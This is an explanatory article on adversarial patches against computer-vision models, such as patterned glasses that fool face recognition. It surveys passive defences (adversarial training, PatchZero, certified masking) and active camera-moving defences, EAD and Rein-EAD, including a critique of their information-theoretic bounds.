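# Active defence against adversarial examples: reinforcement learning for systems that move and look again

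## What are adversarial examples, and what are passive and active defences?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The classic cases involve vision networks that name the object in a photograph, match a face to an identity or find pedestrians in a street. The alteration can be noise across the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice, or it can be small but conspicuous. An adversarial patch alters only one region, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, where the attacker may use any pixels. Patches are the more practical threat, since an attacker can print one and carry it in front of a camera without touching the computer behind it.

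A passive defence works only on the image it is given. An active defence obtains more views before it decides, usually by moving the camera. The two main active systems against patches come from one group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first, EAD. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor, Rein-EAD, which learns where to look by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

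### How an attacker computes a patch

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Take a model f, an image x and its correct label y, and let the loss L measure how badly the model's answer misses y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture so that the loss goes up. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, give the standard form:

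maximise over δ: L( f(x + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, and ε caps its size so that the picture still looks normal. The usual solver, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss responds to each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change beyond ε, and repeats.

A patch attacker accepts a limit on area instead. Outside the patch nothing changes; inside it, anything goes. A physical scene adds a complication, because the camera may see the patch from the front, from the side or from far away, and a pattern tuned to one view can fail in the next. The attacker therefore optimises an average over camera positions, which both Tsinghua papers write as

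maximise over p: Eₛ [ L( f( A(o, p; s) ), y ) ]

Here p is the patch, s is the state of the camera (its position and direction), and o is the clean view from that state. The function A draws the patch into that view in the right perspective, and Eₛ averages over camera states. A patch with a high score works from many positions, though not necessarily all.

### Glasses that change who you are

Patterned glasses are the textbook example. A face recogniser turns each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of the people it has on file. In an impersonation attack, the pattern on the frames pushes the wearer's embedding towards that of a chosen victim, so the recogniser identifies the wearer as the victim. In a dodging attack, the pattern pushes the embedding away from the wearer's own entry, so the recogniser fails to identify the wearer. *A Survey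 on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that impersonation is a targeted attack and dodging is an untargeted one.

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues built the first such glasses in 2016. They printed the frame, cut it out and attached it to an ordinary pair, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes later variants that put adversarial patterns on medical bandages and on face masks, which stopped drawing attention during the pandemic.

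The frames need not be large; those in Wu and colleagues' experiments covered 6.5% of the image. Wu and colleagues used the glasses for dodging, against a recogniser that told ten people apart with 98.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs. They pasted the frames into the photographs digitally, which is easier for the attacker than using printed frames because the pattern does not have to still work after printing or from a different viewpoint.

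### Adversarial training: Defence against Occlusion Attacks

Adversarial training is the oldest passive defence. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to maximise the network's loss, and the network then learns to minimise that loss by predicting the correct label for the altered image.

Most adversarial training used faint noise over the whole picture, and Wu and colleagues tested whether networks trained this way would also withstand the glasses. Even the best variant fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and the training had reduced its accuracy on clean photographs by about 20 points. The same kind of network lost accuracy much more gradually under faint noise, the attack used in its training. Wu and colleagues concluded that faint noise was the wrong training attack for this purpose and replaced it.

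Their substitute, Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), trains the network on images partly covered by adversarial rectangles. The algorithm slides a grey rectangle across each training image to find the position where the loss is highest. It then fixes the rectangle there and runs PGD on the pixels inside it, for 30 or 50 rounds in the face experiments. The network trains on the altered image with its correct label. Trying every position is slow, so a faster version shortlists 30 positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels and searches only those. For faces, the rectangles covered about a tenth of the image.

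This training included no adversarial glasses, but the network resisted them far better than the noise-trained networks did. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, DOA kept over 90% accuracy. A passive defence can therefore generalise beyond the shape it trained on, at least when the new attack also covers a small part of the picture. However, DOA does not prove that the network is robust, and a better search for the rectangle's position or contents might find a weakness that the training search missed.

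### Purification: PatchZero

Purification leaves the classifier as it is and cleans the image first. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, start from the observation that adversarial patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural scenery. Their patch detector gives every pixel a probability of being genuine, and pixels below a threshold of 0.5 count as patch. Because the detector sometimes misses the border, the system widens the suspect region by a few pixels. It then paints the region with the average pixel value of the dataset and passes the result to the classifier:

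X′ = X ⊙ M + X̄ ⊙ (1 − M)

X is the incoming image, X̄ is the average value, and M is a mask that equals 1 on genuine pixels and 0 on the patch. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the glasses example, a successful run would replace the frames on the face with a flat band of colour.

Blanking out a small patch barely reduces accuracy. When Xu and colleagues used the true location of a patch covering 2% of the image to blank it out, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 object classes, stayed within half a percentage point of its clean value. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on finding the patch.

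Other purifiers differ in how they find and treat suspect pixels. JPEG compression, the crudest, re-encodes the image with less detail, which may ruin the pattern, but it barely helped against patches on aerial photographs. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) finds areas where neighbouring pixels change abruptly and smooths them. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a segmentation network to outline the patch, then removes the outlined area. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model, a kind of image generator, with prompts for locating the patch and restoring the picture underneath. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, an independent evaluation, includes LGS, SAC and DIFFender among the defences it compares.

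### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defence works means little without a description of the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the patch with access to a model's parameters, but a defended system may contain more than one model. PatchZero, for example, contains a patch detector and a classifier behind it. An attacker who uses only the classifier's gradients has white-box access to part of the system and ignores the defence. Similarly, an attacker facing EAD or Rein-EAD might have access only to the backbone, the pretrained vision network that turns each image into features, or to the whole defence, including its memory and its choice of movements.

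In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the patch to get past it. LGS detects abrupt changes between pixels, so the independent evaluators added smoothness to the attack's objective. PatchZero turns probabilities into a mask using a threshold, a step function that gives the attacker no useful gradient. Attackers usually replace the step with a smooth curve when computing gradients and keep the real step when running the system. This alone cut PatchZero's accuracy under PGD patches on ImageNet from 75.6% to 55.5%, even though Xu and colleagues had devoted a second stage of training to such attacks.

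Other attackers cannot see the parameters. In a transfer attack, they compute the patch on their own substitute model and rely on it working against the target too. T-SEA, one of the attacks in the independent evaluation, varies both the images and the substitute network during optimisation so that the patch does not depend on details specific to one model. In a query-based attack, they submit images to the target, observe its outputs and adjust the patch by trial and error.

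The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. An impersonation attempt succeeds when the recogniser accepts the wearer as the chosen victim, and a dodging attempt succeeds when it fails to match the wearer. A lower rate is better for the defender. The DOA and PatchZero papers instead report accuracy under attack, where higher is better.

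### The case against passive defence

Wu, Yang and colleagues criticise passive defences for treating each flat image on its own and ignoring the three-dimensional scene behind it. A purifier has only one frame to work with, whereas a person who doubts what they see can move and look again. They also argue that passive defences depend on assumptions about the attacker, which leaves them open to unforeseen attacks and to attacks designed to get round them.

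The first complaint is true by definition, and how much it matters is an empirical question. The second seems about half right. DOA does assume a small occlusion, and PatchZero assumes that patches look unnatural, which an attacker can try to avoid by using a patch that resembles something like a picture of a dog. In the independent evaluation, a narrow assumption failed badly. With the original SAC, a person detector scored about 4% in average precision (a combined measure of missed people and false alarms) against AdvCloak, a type of rectangular patch. After the evaluators retrained SAC on a broader collection of patches that excluded AdvCloak, the score rose to 71%. Part of the weakness therefore lay in the training data, and better data can repair that part without moving the camera.

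### What passive defences can guarantee

Passive defences have practical advantages. They need no motor and no time to move round the object, so they work with a fixed security camera or an existing photograph. Some also come with a mathematical guarantee.

The best known is PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), which works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks placed so that at least one will fully cover a patch up to an assumed size, wherever the attacker puts it. The system classifies one copy of the image per mask and, if all the labels agree, returns that label. If they disagree, one of the minority labels may come from a copy whose mask hid the patch. The system checks this by adding each mask in turn to each minority copy. If the first mask already hid the patch, adding a second should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second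 masks will hide it, and the label will usually change. The system accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

PatchCleanser's guarantee comes from a test on clean, labelled images. If the classifier labels an image correctly under every possible pair of masks, then no single patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser misclassify it, whatever the patch's pattern or position, and even if the attacker knows the defence and its parameters in full. Neither DOA nor PatchZero can give a comparable guarantee. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this test. On ImageNet, with a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images and classified 83.9% of unpatched ones correctly.

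Certified defences often need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, according to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). PatchCURE reduces this by running the first part of the network once and then masking the resulting features instead of pixels. That first part is restricted so that each feature depends on only a small area of the image. PatchCURE's fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended model but certify fewer images.

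*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masking. Its masks hide every possible patch position k times. When the masked copies disagree, the system returns a label that occurs exactly k times or, if there is none, the majority label. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. That figure needs an outside check before anyone relies on it as a guarantee. PatchCleanser has a second round because an informed attacker may be able to control the labels of copies in which the patch still shows. If one of those copies also received the true label, the count would be k + 1, and CertMask's rule would fall back on a majority that the attacker may control.

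All these guarantees have a narrow scope. PatchCleanser's main result covers one square patch, whose size the defender must estimate in advance. The adversarial glasses are not square and cover about three times that area. The certificate gives the fraction of clean test images on which no patch could succeed. It does not guarantee the result for the image now in front of the camera, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defences can never certify an image once a patch on it has changed the classifier's answer. Its own method, which applies up to four masks, can certify such images. On ImageNet it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of them, compared with none for PatchCURE. The patch in that test was 16 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, or half a percent of the area.

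### What makes a defence active

Explaining active defence requires a few terms from reinforcement learning. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, here a camera and the networks that steer it and interpret its images. An action is one movement of the camera. The agent's policy is the rule that picks the next action. In EAD and Rein-EAD, the policy is a neural network whose input is the belief, a running internal summary of all the views so far. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, for example high when it names the right person and low when it does not. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries many sequences of movements, and the policy is adjusted to make those that earned more reward more likely. With the glasses, the agent might start face to face with the wearer, favour the wrong identity, then move to one side and revise its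 answer. Nobody has to label the side view as the better one, because the reward for the final answer is also used to adjust how the policy chooses movements.

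## Why might a second look defeat an adversarial patch?

Moving to one side of the wearer helps only if the pattern on the glasses works less well from there. In July 2017, years before EAD, two groups of researchers publicly disagreed about whether adversarial patterns still work when the viewpoint changes.

### The dispute about moving cameras

The dispute began with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2017), which argued that an altered stop sign posed little danger to a self-driving car. The car films the sign from many distances as it approaches. If the pattern fools the detector at only a few of them, the detector still recognises the sign in most frames, and a running majority vote over the frames gives the right answer.

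To test this, the group cropped the signs out of 100 photographs taken from a car. They altered each crop with three standard attacks against YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. The iterative attack, a relative of PGD, gave the most informative results. From half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. From a metre and a half, it found 27% and 28%. The attack made almost no difference at the longer distance, but YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered signs.

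When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier, however, one attack produced a coarser pattern that did more damage from further away. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and weakens at others. To test YOLO on the road, they fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. They barely tested the camera's angle, but in one small laboratory experiment YOLO labelled an altered sign as a toilet from a single close-up angle.

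These experiments were seriously limited because all three attacks optimised the pattern for one digital image, so nothing in the optimisation rewarded a pattern for still working at a different distance. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could construct patterns that work under most viewing conditions.

### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, and agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. An attack had made a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right label. Athalye then optimised the picture over random rescalings, rotations and shifts, and the new version fooled the classifier across all of them. He told Quartz, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that his team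 had reproduced the Illinois result "in a sense" before trying to break it.

The full method is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write as

maximise over x′: Eₜ [ log P( y* | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here x is the original picture or surface texture, x′ is the altered version, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is one way the camera might see the object, such as a particular rotation, distance and lighting. The first term rewards an x′ that produces y* on average over these views. The second penalises visible change, measured by a distance d and weighted by λ. The algorithm solves this with PGD, drawing a fresh sample of views at each step. For solid objects this requires gradients through the 3D rendering, which are easy to compute because, for any fixed pose and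 lighting, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The patch objective in the Tsinghua papers has the same structure.

Athalye and colleagues used EoT to alter 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For simulated 3D objects the average was 83.4%, though the attack was much weaker on a few of them. They then 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and got 10 right. A majority vote over those views would have given the attacker's label for both objects.

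This refuted the general claim that changing the view defeats adversarial examples, but it did not refute all of the Illinois argument. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier, and they optimised the printed objects for any rotation but only for camera distances between 2.5 and 3 units. Lu and colleagues had written mostly about distance, and about detectors, which have to find an object before they label it. Athalye and colleagues also noted that EoT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of views, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the object.

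In October, the Illinois group reported that signs built to fool a classifier did not fool standard detectors (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). By December, three of the four authors had fooled detectors too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a stop sign's surface to lower the detector's average score over frames from a dozen videos of a camera approaching stop signs. All three of their patterns worked when pasted into video, but only the most extreme worked reliably as a printed sign. The detector Faster R-CNN found the brighter print of that pattern in 1 of 35 frames against a background of trees, but in 22 of 24 close-up frames against open sky. Small stickers on part of the sign mostly failed.

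In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a poster covering a stop sign fooled the YOLO detector in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and stickers fooled it in 63.5%. A vote that counted every frame equally would therefore tend to go wrong. But the stickers failed in more than a third of frames, and a defender could benefit from those frames if it could find them or give them more weight.

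### How evidence from several views adds up

Suppose a face recogniser is choosing between the wearer's true identity and the victim the glasses imitate, and starts at even odds. Under Bayes' rule, each new view multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the view fits one identity than the other. If the first view, straight on, favours the victim 9 to 1, the odds of the true identity become 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

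Suppose the first view leaves the odds of the correct answer at 1/9. If the patch fails from the side, each later view might multiply those odds by 4, raising them to 4/9, then 16/9, then 64/9. If the patch works from every angle, each later view instead divides the odds by 9.

| Views so far | Probability of the truth if the patch fails in later views | Probability of the truth if the patch works in every view |
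|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 64% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.02% |

In the first case, a third look overturns the error, but a second does not. In the second case, more looks make the defender more certain of the wrong person. The benefit of looking again therefore depends on finding views where the patch fails.

With random views and the same ratios, the odds drift towards the truth only if the patch fails in more than about 61% of views, because a deceptive view shifts the odds further than a clean one shifts them back. A defender that can choose its views might succeed even if the patch fails in far fewer, as long as it can tell where those views are. Comparing any learned policy with random movement is therefore an important test.

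The calculation also assumes that the views are independent, meaning that once the true identity is fixed, an error in one view does not make an error in the next more likely. Two images taken a centimetre apart break this assumption. The second adds almost no information, so a system that counts it as fresh evidence becomes overconfident. A patch optimised over many views breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because it causes the same error in all of them. A defender that allowed for this would give less weight to repeated identifications of the victim, and would seek views that hide the frames or show them at an angle the attacker probably did not plan for.

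### Active perception

The idea of moving to see better is much older than adversarial patches. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace it to the early days of robotics. In 1971, H. Barrow and R. Popplestone suggested that a recognition program could move around an object to gather information and resolve ambiguities, though they offered no method for doing so.

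Ruzena Bajcsy defined the idea in 1988. Most machine perception at the time analysed data that the system had not helped choose, and she objected in *Active Perception* that "We do not just see, we look". She treated sensing as a control problem, in which the system uses its current interpretation of the scene to decide what data to collect next. In the same year, Yiannis Aloimonos and two colleagues called an observer active when it controls the geometry of its sensors to improve what it perceives. Both Tsinghua papers cite this work as a foundation.

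Bajcsy and colleagues gave a stricter definition in 2016. An active perceiver knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to sense and decides how, when and where. They exclude pre-programmed loops, so a security camera that sweeps a room on a timetable would not qualify. One of their examples is a robot making a salad. A knife detector that is right 90% of the time would send the robot's hand to the wrong object one time in ten. The robot does better to treat a detection as a hint about where to look, and to change its position or move a bowl if it cannot find the knife.

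The idea behind active perception is that a system perceives more reliably when it chooses its observations to suit its task and what it is currently uncertain about. This may not hold against an adversary. Nobody placed the bowl to defeat the robot's next move, but an attacker using EoT plans for the camera's movements in advance.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

To act on its doubts, a defender needs a measure of them. The usual choice is the entropy of its prediction:

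H = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers. With two candidates, entropy is 1 bit at 50–50 and falls to zero as one candidate becomes certain. An obvious strategy is to keep moving while entropy is high and stop when it is low. In their EAD paper, Wu and colleagues write that patches cause "abnormally high uncertainty", which the defender reduces by exploring.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), one of the two papers they cite for this, mostly found the opposite. Smith and Gal attacked a network that told cats from dogs, using faint noise over the whole picture, so the results may not apply directly to patches. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network 20 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and compared two measures. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction.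 Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the separate runs, and it measures how much the runs disagree.

Smith and Gal scored each measure by the probability that a random adversarial image looks more uncertain than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against the two stronger attacks, entropy scored between 0.05 and 0.07, so the network was nearly always more confident about the adversarial images. Mutual information did better, at about 0.66 to 0.73, but was close to guessing against a simpler one-step attack. Entropy was low because an attack that raises the probability of one wrong label also concentrates the prediction on that label. Low entropy also limits mutual information, which can never exceed it.

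Other experiments have found higher entropy under attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), every network's predictions tended to be less certain for adversarial recordings, and entropy was the most reliable uncertainty measure tested. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that the best measure depended on the attack. Measures of disagreement between plausible models did poorly against a one-step attack but best against PGD.

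Attack strength may explain some of the conflict. According to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), uncertainty tracks an attack's strength only when the network's confidence is low, around the point where its prediction starts to change. A weak attack might leave the network uncertain between two labels, while a stronger one pushes it past that point, so that it chooses the wrong label with high confidence.

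An attacker can also try to evade the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested a detector that flags an input when randomised runs of a network disagree about it. It caught 96% of adversarial digits from two older attacks but only 75% from a stronger one. Because the detector relies on disagreement, an attacker can look for an input on which all the runs give the same wrong answer.

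In the glasses example, a camera that moved only to reduce entropy would choose a second deceptive view over a clean one. The entropy is 0.47 bits after the first deceptive view. A clean second view moves the defender towards the truth but raises the entropy to 0.89 bits, while a second deceptive view lowers it to about 0.1. Training for EAD and Rein-EAD also penalises wrong answers, which works against choosing the deceptive view.

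A moving camera might also detect an attack by checking whether its views disagree. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) applied this idea to driving by comparing the objects detected in two video frames and treating inconsistency as a sign of attack. It also found that tracking objects over time makes attacks harder, although carefully crafted ones still succeed. Comparing frames would probably miss a pattern that produces the same wrong label in both, as the printed turtle usually did.

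## How does a defender that moves its camera work?

EAD and Rein-EAD use trained networks to decide which frames to trust and where to look next. A fixed rule for comparing frames can flag a possible attack, but it cannot make either decision. In both systems, a perception model combines the views and identifies the face, and a policy chooses the next camera movement. Rein-EAD trains the policy differently from EAD.

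### One episode

Suppose the wearer of the adversarial glasses stands in front of the camera. In the face experiments, one round of the loop goes like this:

1. The camera delivers a colour image 112 pixels square.
2. The backbone turns the image into 512 numbers. It is a face-recognition network called IResNet-50, which Wu and colleagues took ready-trained and froze, so it is as easy to fool as it was before.
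3. A transformer, a type of network that weighs the items in a sequence against each other, reads these numbers together with those from all earlier views. This produces the updated belief.
4. From the belief, the system computes one merged embedding of the face and compares it with the embedding on file. It accepts a match if their similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, passes a threshold (0.24 in EAD's published examples).
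5. The policy turns the belief into a camera movement, and a renderer draws the face from the new position.

EAD takes up to four views and Rein-EAD up to 16. The prediction after the last view is the final answer.

Both systems keep the misleading numbers from the first view in the sequence, instead of trying to find the patch and paint over it as PatchZero does. The transformer has to learn to give those numbers less weight when later views indicate a different person.

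Wu and colleagues used almost the same design to detect cars, with a YOLO detector as the backbone. The transformer merges a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features from each view and passes the result back to the detector, which draws boxes around the cars.

### The formal version

Both papers describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means the agent receives an observation, here an image, and has to infer the rest of the state. The scene x, a 3D head with true identity y, stays fixed during an episode.

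| Symbol | General meaning | In the face experiments |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ, from the set 𝒮 | State at step t | The camera's yaw (left–right angle) and pitch (up–down angle) |
| aₜ, from the set 𝒜 | Action | A change in yaw and a change in pitch |
| 𝒯 | Transition rule | sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ |
| oₜ, from the set 𝒪 | Observation | The image |
| 𝒵 | Observation rule | oₜ = R(sₜ, x), where R is the renderer |

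A camera 5° to the right of the face that chooses a yaw change of 15° to the left ends up 10° to the left. The attacker's patch p then enters the image through the drawing function A from the patch objective, giving o′ₜ = A(oₜ, p; sₜ). The two networks complete the loop:

{ŷₜ, bₜ} = f( o′ₜ, bₜ₋₁; θ )  and  aₜ ~ π( bₜ; φ )

The perception model f, with parameters θ, combines the new image with the old belief bₜ₋₁ to give a prediction ŷₜ and a new belief bₜ. The policy π, with parameters φ, then samples a movement based on the new belief. A POMDP normally includes a reward, but EAD has none because it learns directly from its prediction errors.

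The camera can turn only within narrow limits of ±0.35 in yaw and ±0.25 in pitch, or about 20° and 14°, taking the values as radians. Yang and colleagues explain that the limits stop the agent from "cheating" by moving to an angle that hides the patch. The renderer also keeps the distance to the face constant, so the camera moves along part of a sphere around the head. The defender therefore cannot use changes of distance, which weakened the patterns in the Illinois experiments.

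### How EAD learns to move

Training the perception model is ordinary supervised learning. The model predicts a label, and the algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the error. The policy is harder to train because it never predicts a label. It affects the error only by moving the camera, which changes the next image. Training the policy therefore requires information about how each pixel would change if the camera moved slightly further.

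EG3D, a generative model that can draw a face from many angles, makes this possible. Wu and colleagues used it to turn photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, into 3D heads. EG3D is differentiable, so an algorithm can compute how its output responds to small changes in the camera's position. The chain rule then connects the error after the next view to the policy:

∂Lₜ₊₁/∂φ = ∂Lₜ₊₁/∂oₜ₊₁ · ∂oₜ₊₁/∂sₜ₊₁ · ∂sₜ₊₁/∂aₜ · ∂aₜ/∂φ

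From right to left, the factors describe how the policy's parameters change the movement, how the movement changes the camera's position, how the position changes the image, and how the image changes the error. The factor linking movement to position is trivial because the new position is just the old one plus the movement. The renderer supplies the factor linking position to image.

The algorithm updates both networks after every two views, the shortest sequence that contains a movement and its result. In a four-view episode, it uses the error after view 2 to adjust how the policy moves the camera from view 1 to view 2, and the error after view 4 to adjust the move from view 3 to view 4. It does not reinforce a move whose benefit first appears two views later.

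Short updates save memory. When Wu and colleagues later attacked EAD by computing gradients through a whole four-view episode, they needed nearly 90 GB of graphics memory until they switched to a slower method that stores less.

Wu and colleagues also found training unstable when both networks started from scratch, because an untrained perception model gives the policy useless feedback. They first trained the perception model alone for 50 passes through the data, using views from random movements, and then trained both networks together for another 50. The faces came from 2,500 people, and 40% of the training data carried a patch of random noise.

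### What the policy is looking for

Wu and colleagues explain the policy's behaviour through conditional mutual information. This measures how much a new view reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, given what the defender already believes:

I( oₜ; y | bₜ₋₁ ) = H( y | bₜ₋₁ ) − H( y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ )

Here H is entropy. A camera that moved only to lower entropy would choose a second deceptive view of the glasses over a clean one. Mutual information measures how well views from a given position reveal the true label, averaged over many cases, so confident errors don't raise it. But those cases come from the training data. A policy trained on random noise, which is unlikely to resemble anyone in particular, might misjudge which views are informative when the glasses imitate a chosen victim.

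Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for real images, so Wu and colleagues use a lower bound from a training loss called InfoNCE. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as a matching exercise. Take K scenes and their K labels. For one scene, the model gives each label a score sₖ for how well it fits, with s₁ going to the correct label. The loss is

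L = −E [ log( exp(s₁) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ) ]

and the standard bound is

I ≥ log K − L

If K is 4, a model that guesses gives each label a probability of one quarter, so its loss is log 4 and the bound is zero. A model that always gives the right label a probability of 1 has zero loss, so the bound is log 4, or 2 bits. The bound cannot exceed log K, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that it is loose when the true mutual information is higher. EAD's joint training used batches of 48, which caps the bound at about 5.6 bits, whereas telling 2,500 equally likely people apart takes 11.3 bits.

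### Errors in the printed bound

The two Tsinghua papers print the bound with different constants, and neither matches the standard form. The EAD paper sums the logarithms for all K scenes where it should average them. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so the printed inequality still holds but is much weaker than necessary. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with the correct form.

The Rein-EAD paper averages correctly and puts a factor of 1/K inside the denominator. That factor already accounts for log K, so no constant should remain. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), a paper on improving InfoNCE, gives the same form without one. But Yang and colleagues also subtract log(K)/K from the mutual information, which makes the inequality false. If a view is useless and the model scores every label equally, both the bound and the mutual information are zero, and the inequality becomes 0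 ≤ −log(K)/K, which is wrong for any K above 1.

These slips do not change which policy is best, since a constant affects every policy equally. The choice of wrong labels is a more serious problem, because both papers take them from other scenes in the batch and ignore what the defender already believes. If the defender has already identified the wearer with certainty, another view adds nothing and the conditional mutual information is zero. But the model can still pick the right name out of the batch, so the formula gives a value close to log K. The formula actually bounds the total information in the belief and the new view together. Maximising this total still favours the most informative next view, because the information in the old belief is already fixed when the policy chooses its next move.

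There is also a simpler route to the same conclusion. In the face experiments, Wu and colleagues did not train with InfoNCE at all. They used the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct person. An earlier line of their own proof covers this case:

I( oₜ; y | bₜ₋₁ ) ≥ H( y | bₜ₋₁ ) − E [ −log q( y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ ) ]

Here q is the model's predicted probability. The first term on the right does not depend on the next movement, so a policy that lowers the classification loss at the next view raises a lower bound on the information that view provides. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best policy for this loss always picks the most informative next view. Wu and colleagues call this greedy informative exploration.

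A real network has limited data and capacity, so the argument describes an ideal that EAD may or may not approach. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their proposed correction gave more accurate estimates but did not improve the features that networks learned for other tasks. A network trained with InfoNCE can therefore work well for reasons that have little to do with measuring information accurately.

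### Three faults in EAD

Yang and colleagues, who include several of EAD's creators, find three faults in it.

The first is that EAD often returns to views it has already seen. They show this by plotting some of its camera paths on a map of the prediction error at each yaw and pitch. They blame greedy choice, but that doesn't fully explain the repeats. In the simulator, the same camera position always gives the same image, so a repeated view adds no information as long as the belief still contains the first one. A greedy policy would prefer any new view that adds some. The repeats suggest instead that EAD's policy doesn't always make the best greedy choice, or that its belief has lost some of what it saw.

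EAD also needs a differentiable simulator, and few environments provide one. For their experiments on scanned 3D objects, Yang and colleagues used a renderer that can compute gradients for an object's texture but not for the camera's movement. An attacker can use the texture gradients to optimise a patch, but EAD's training algorithm cannot run without gradients for the camera's movement. A physical camera in an ordinary room doesn't provide those either.

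The third complaint is that training through the simulator takes a lot of compute and is numerically unstable, because gradients can shrink towards zero as they pass back through it. Yang and colleagues' table gives 188 GPU hours for Rein-EAD and 175 for EAD, although they write that Rein-EAD trains faster. Rein-EAD's episodes are up to four times as long, so it could still use less compute per view.

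### When greedy choice loses

The alternative to greedy exploration is to judge a whole sequence of movements by the information the defender has at the end. Yang and colleagues call this accumulative informative exploration, and Rein-EAD is meant to achieve it by optimising the prediction made after the last view.

The two can differ. In a small example, the wearer is one of four equally likely people, so the defender starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The camera faces the wearer, can shift one position at a time and has two moves remaining. The left view shows an ear that narrows the choice to two people, and the camera can't move any further left. The right view shows nothing useful, but from there the camera can reach a full profile that identifies the wearer.

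| First move | Information gained | Second move | Information gained | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 bit | Back to the front | 0 bits | 50% |
| Right | 0 bits | Full profile | 2 bits | 100% |

A greedy policy goes left because that move gains 1 bit of information immediately, while going right gains none. After that, it can guess correctly only half the time at best. A policy that plans both moves goes right first.

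This kind of trap is unlikely in the face simulator. According to the limits in both papers, a single action can change the yaw by up to 0.35 in either direction, so a camera that starts at the front can reach any permitted view in one move.

Greedy choice can also fail when views are useful only in combination. Suppose two candidates differ only in whether a mark on the left cheek matches one on the right. Either side view alone leaves the odds at 50–50, while both together give the full 1 bit. If the camera has two moves and a view from above gives 0.1 bits, a greedy policy looks there first and then has too few moves left to see both cheeks. Planning ahead would help here even if the camera could jump to any view.

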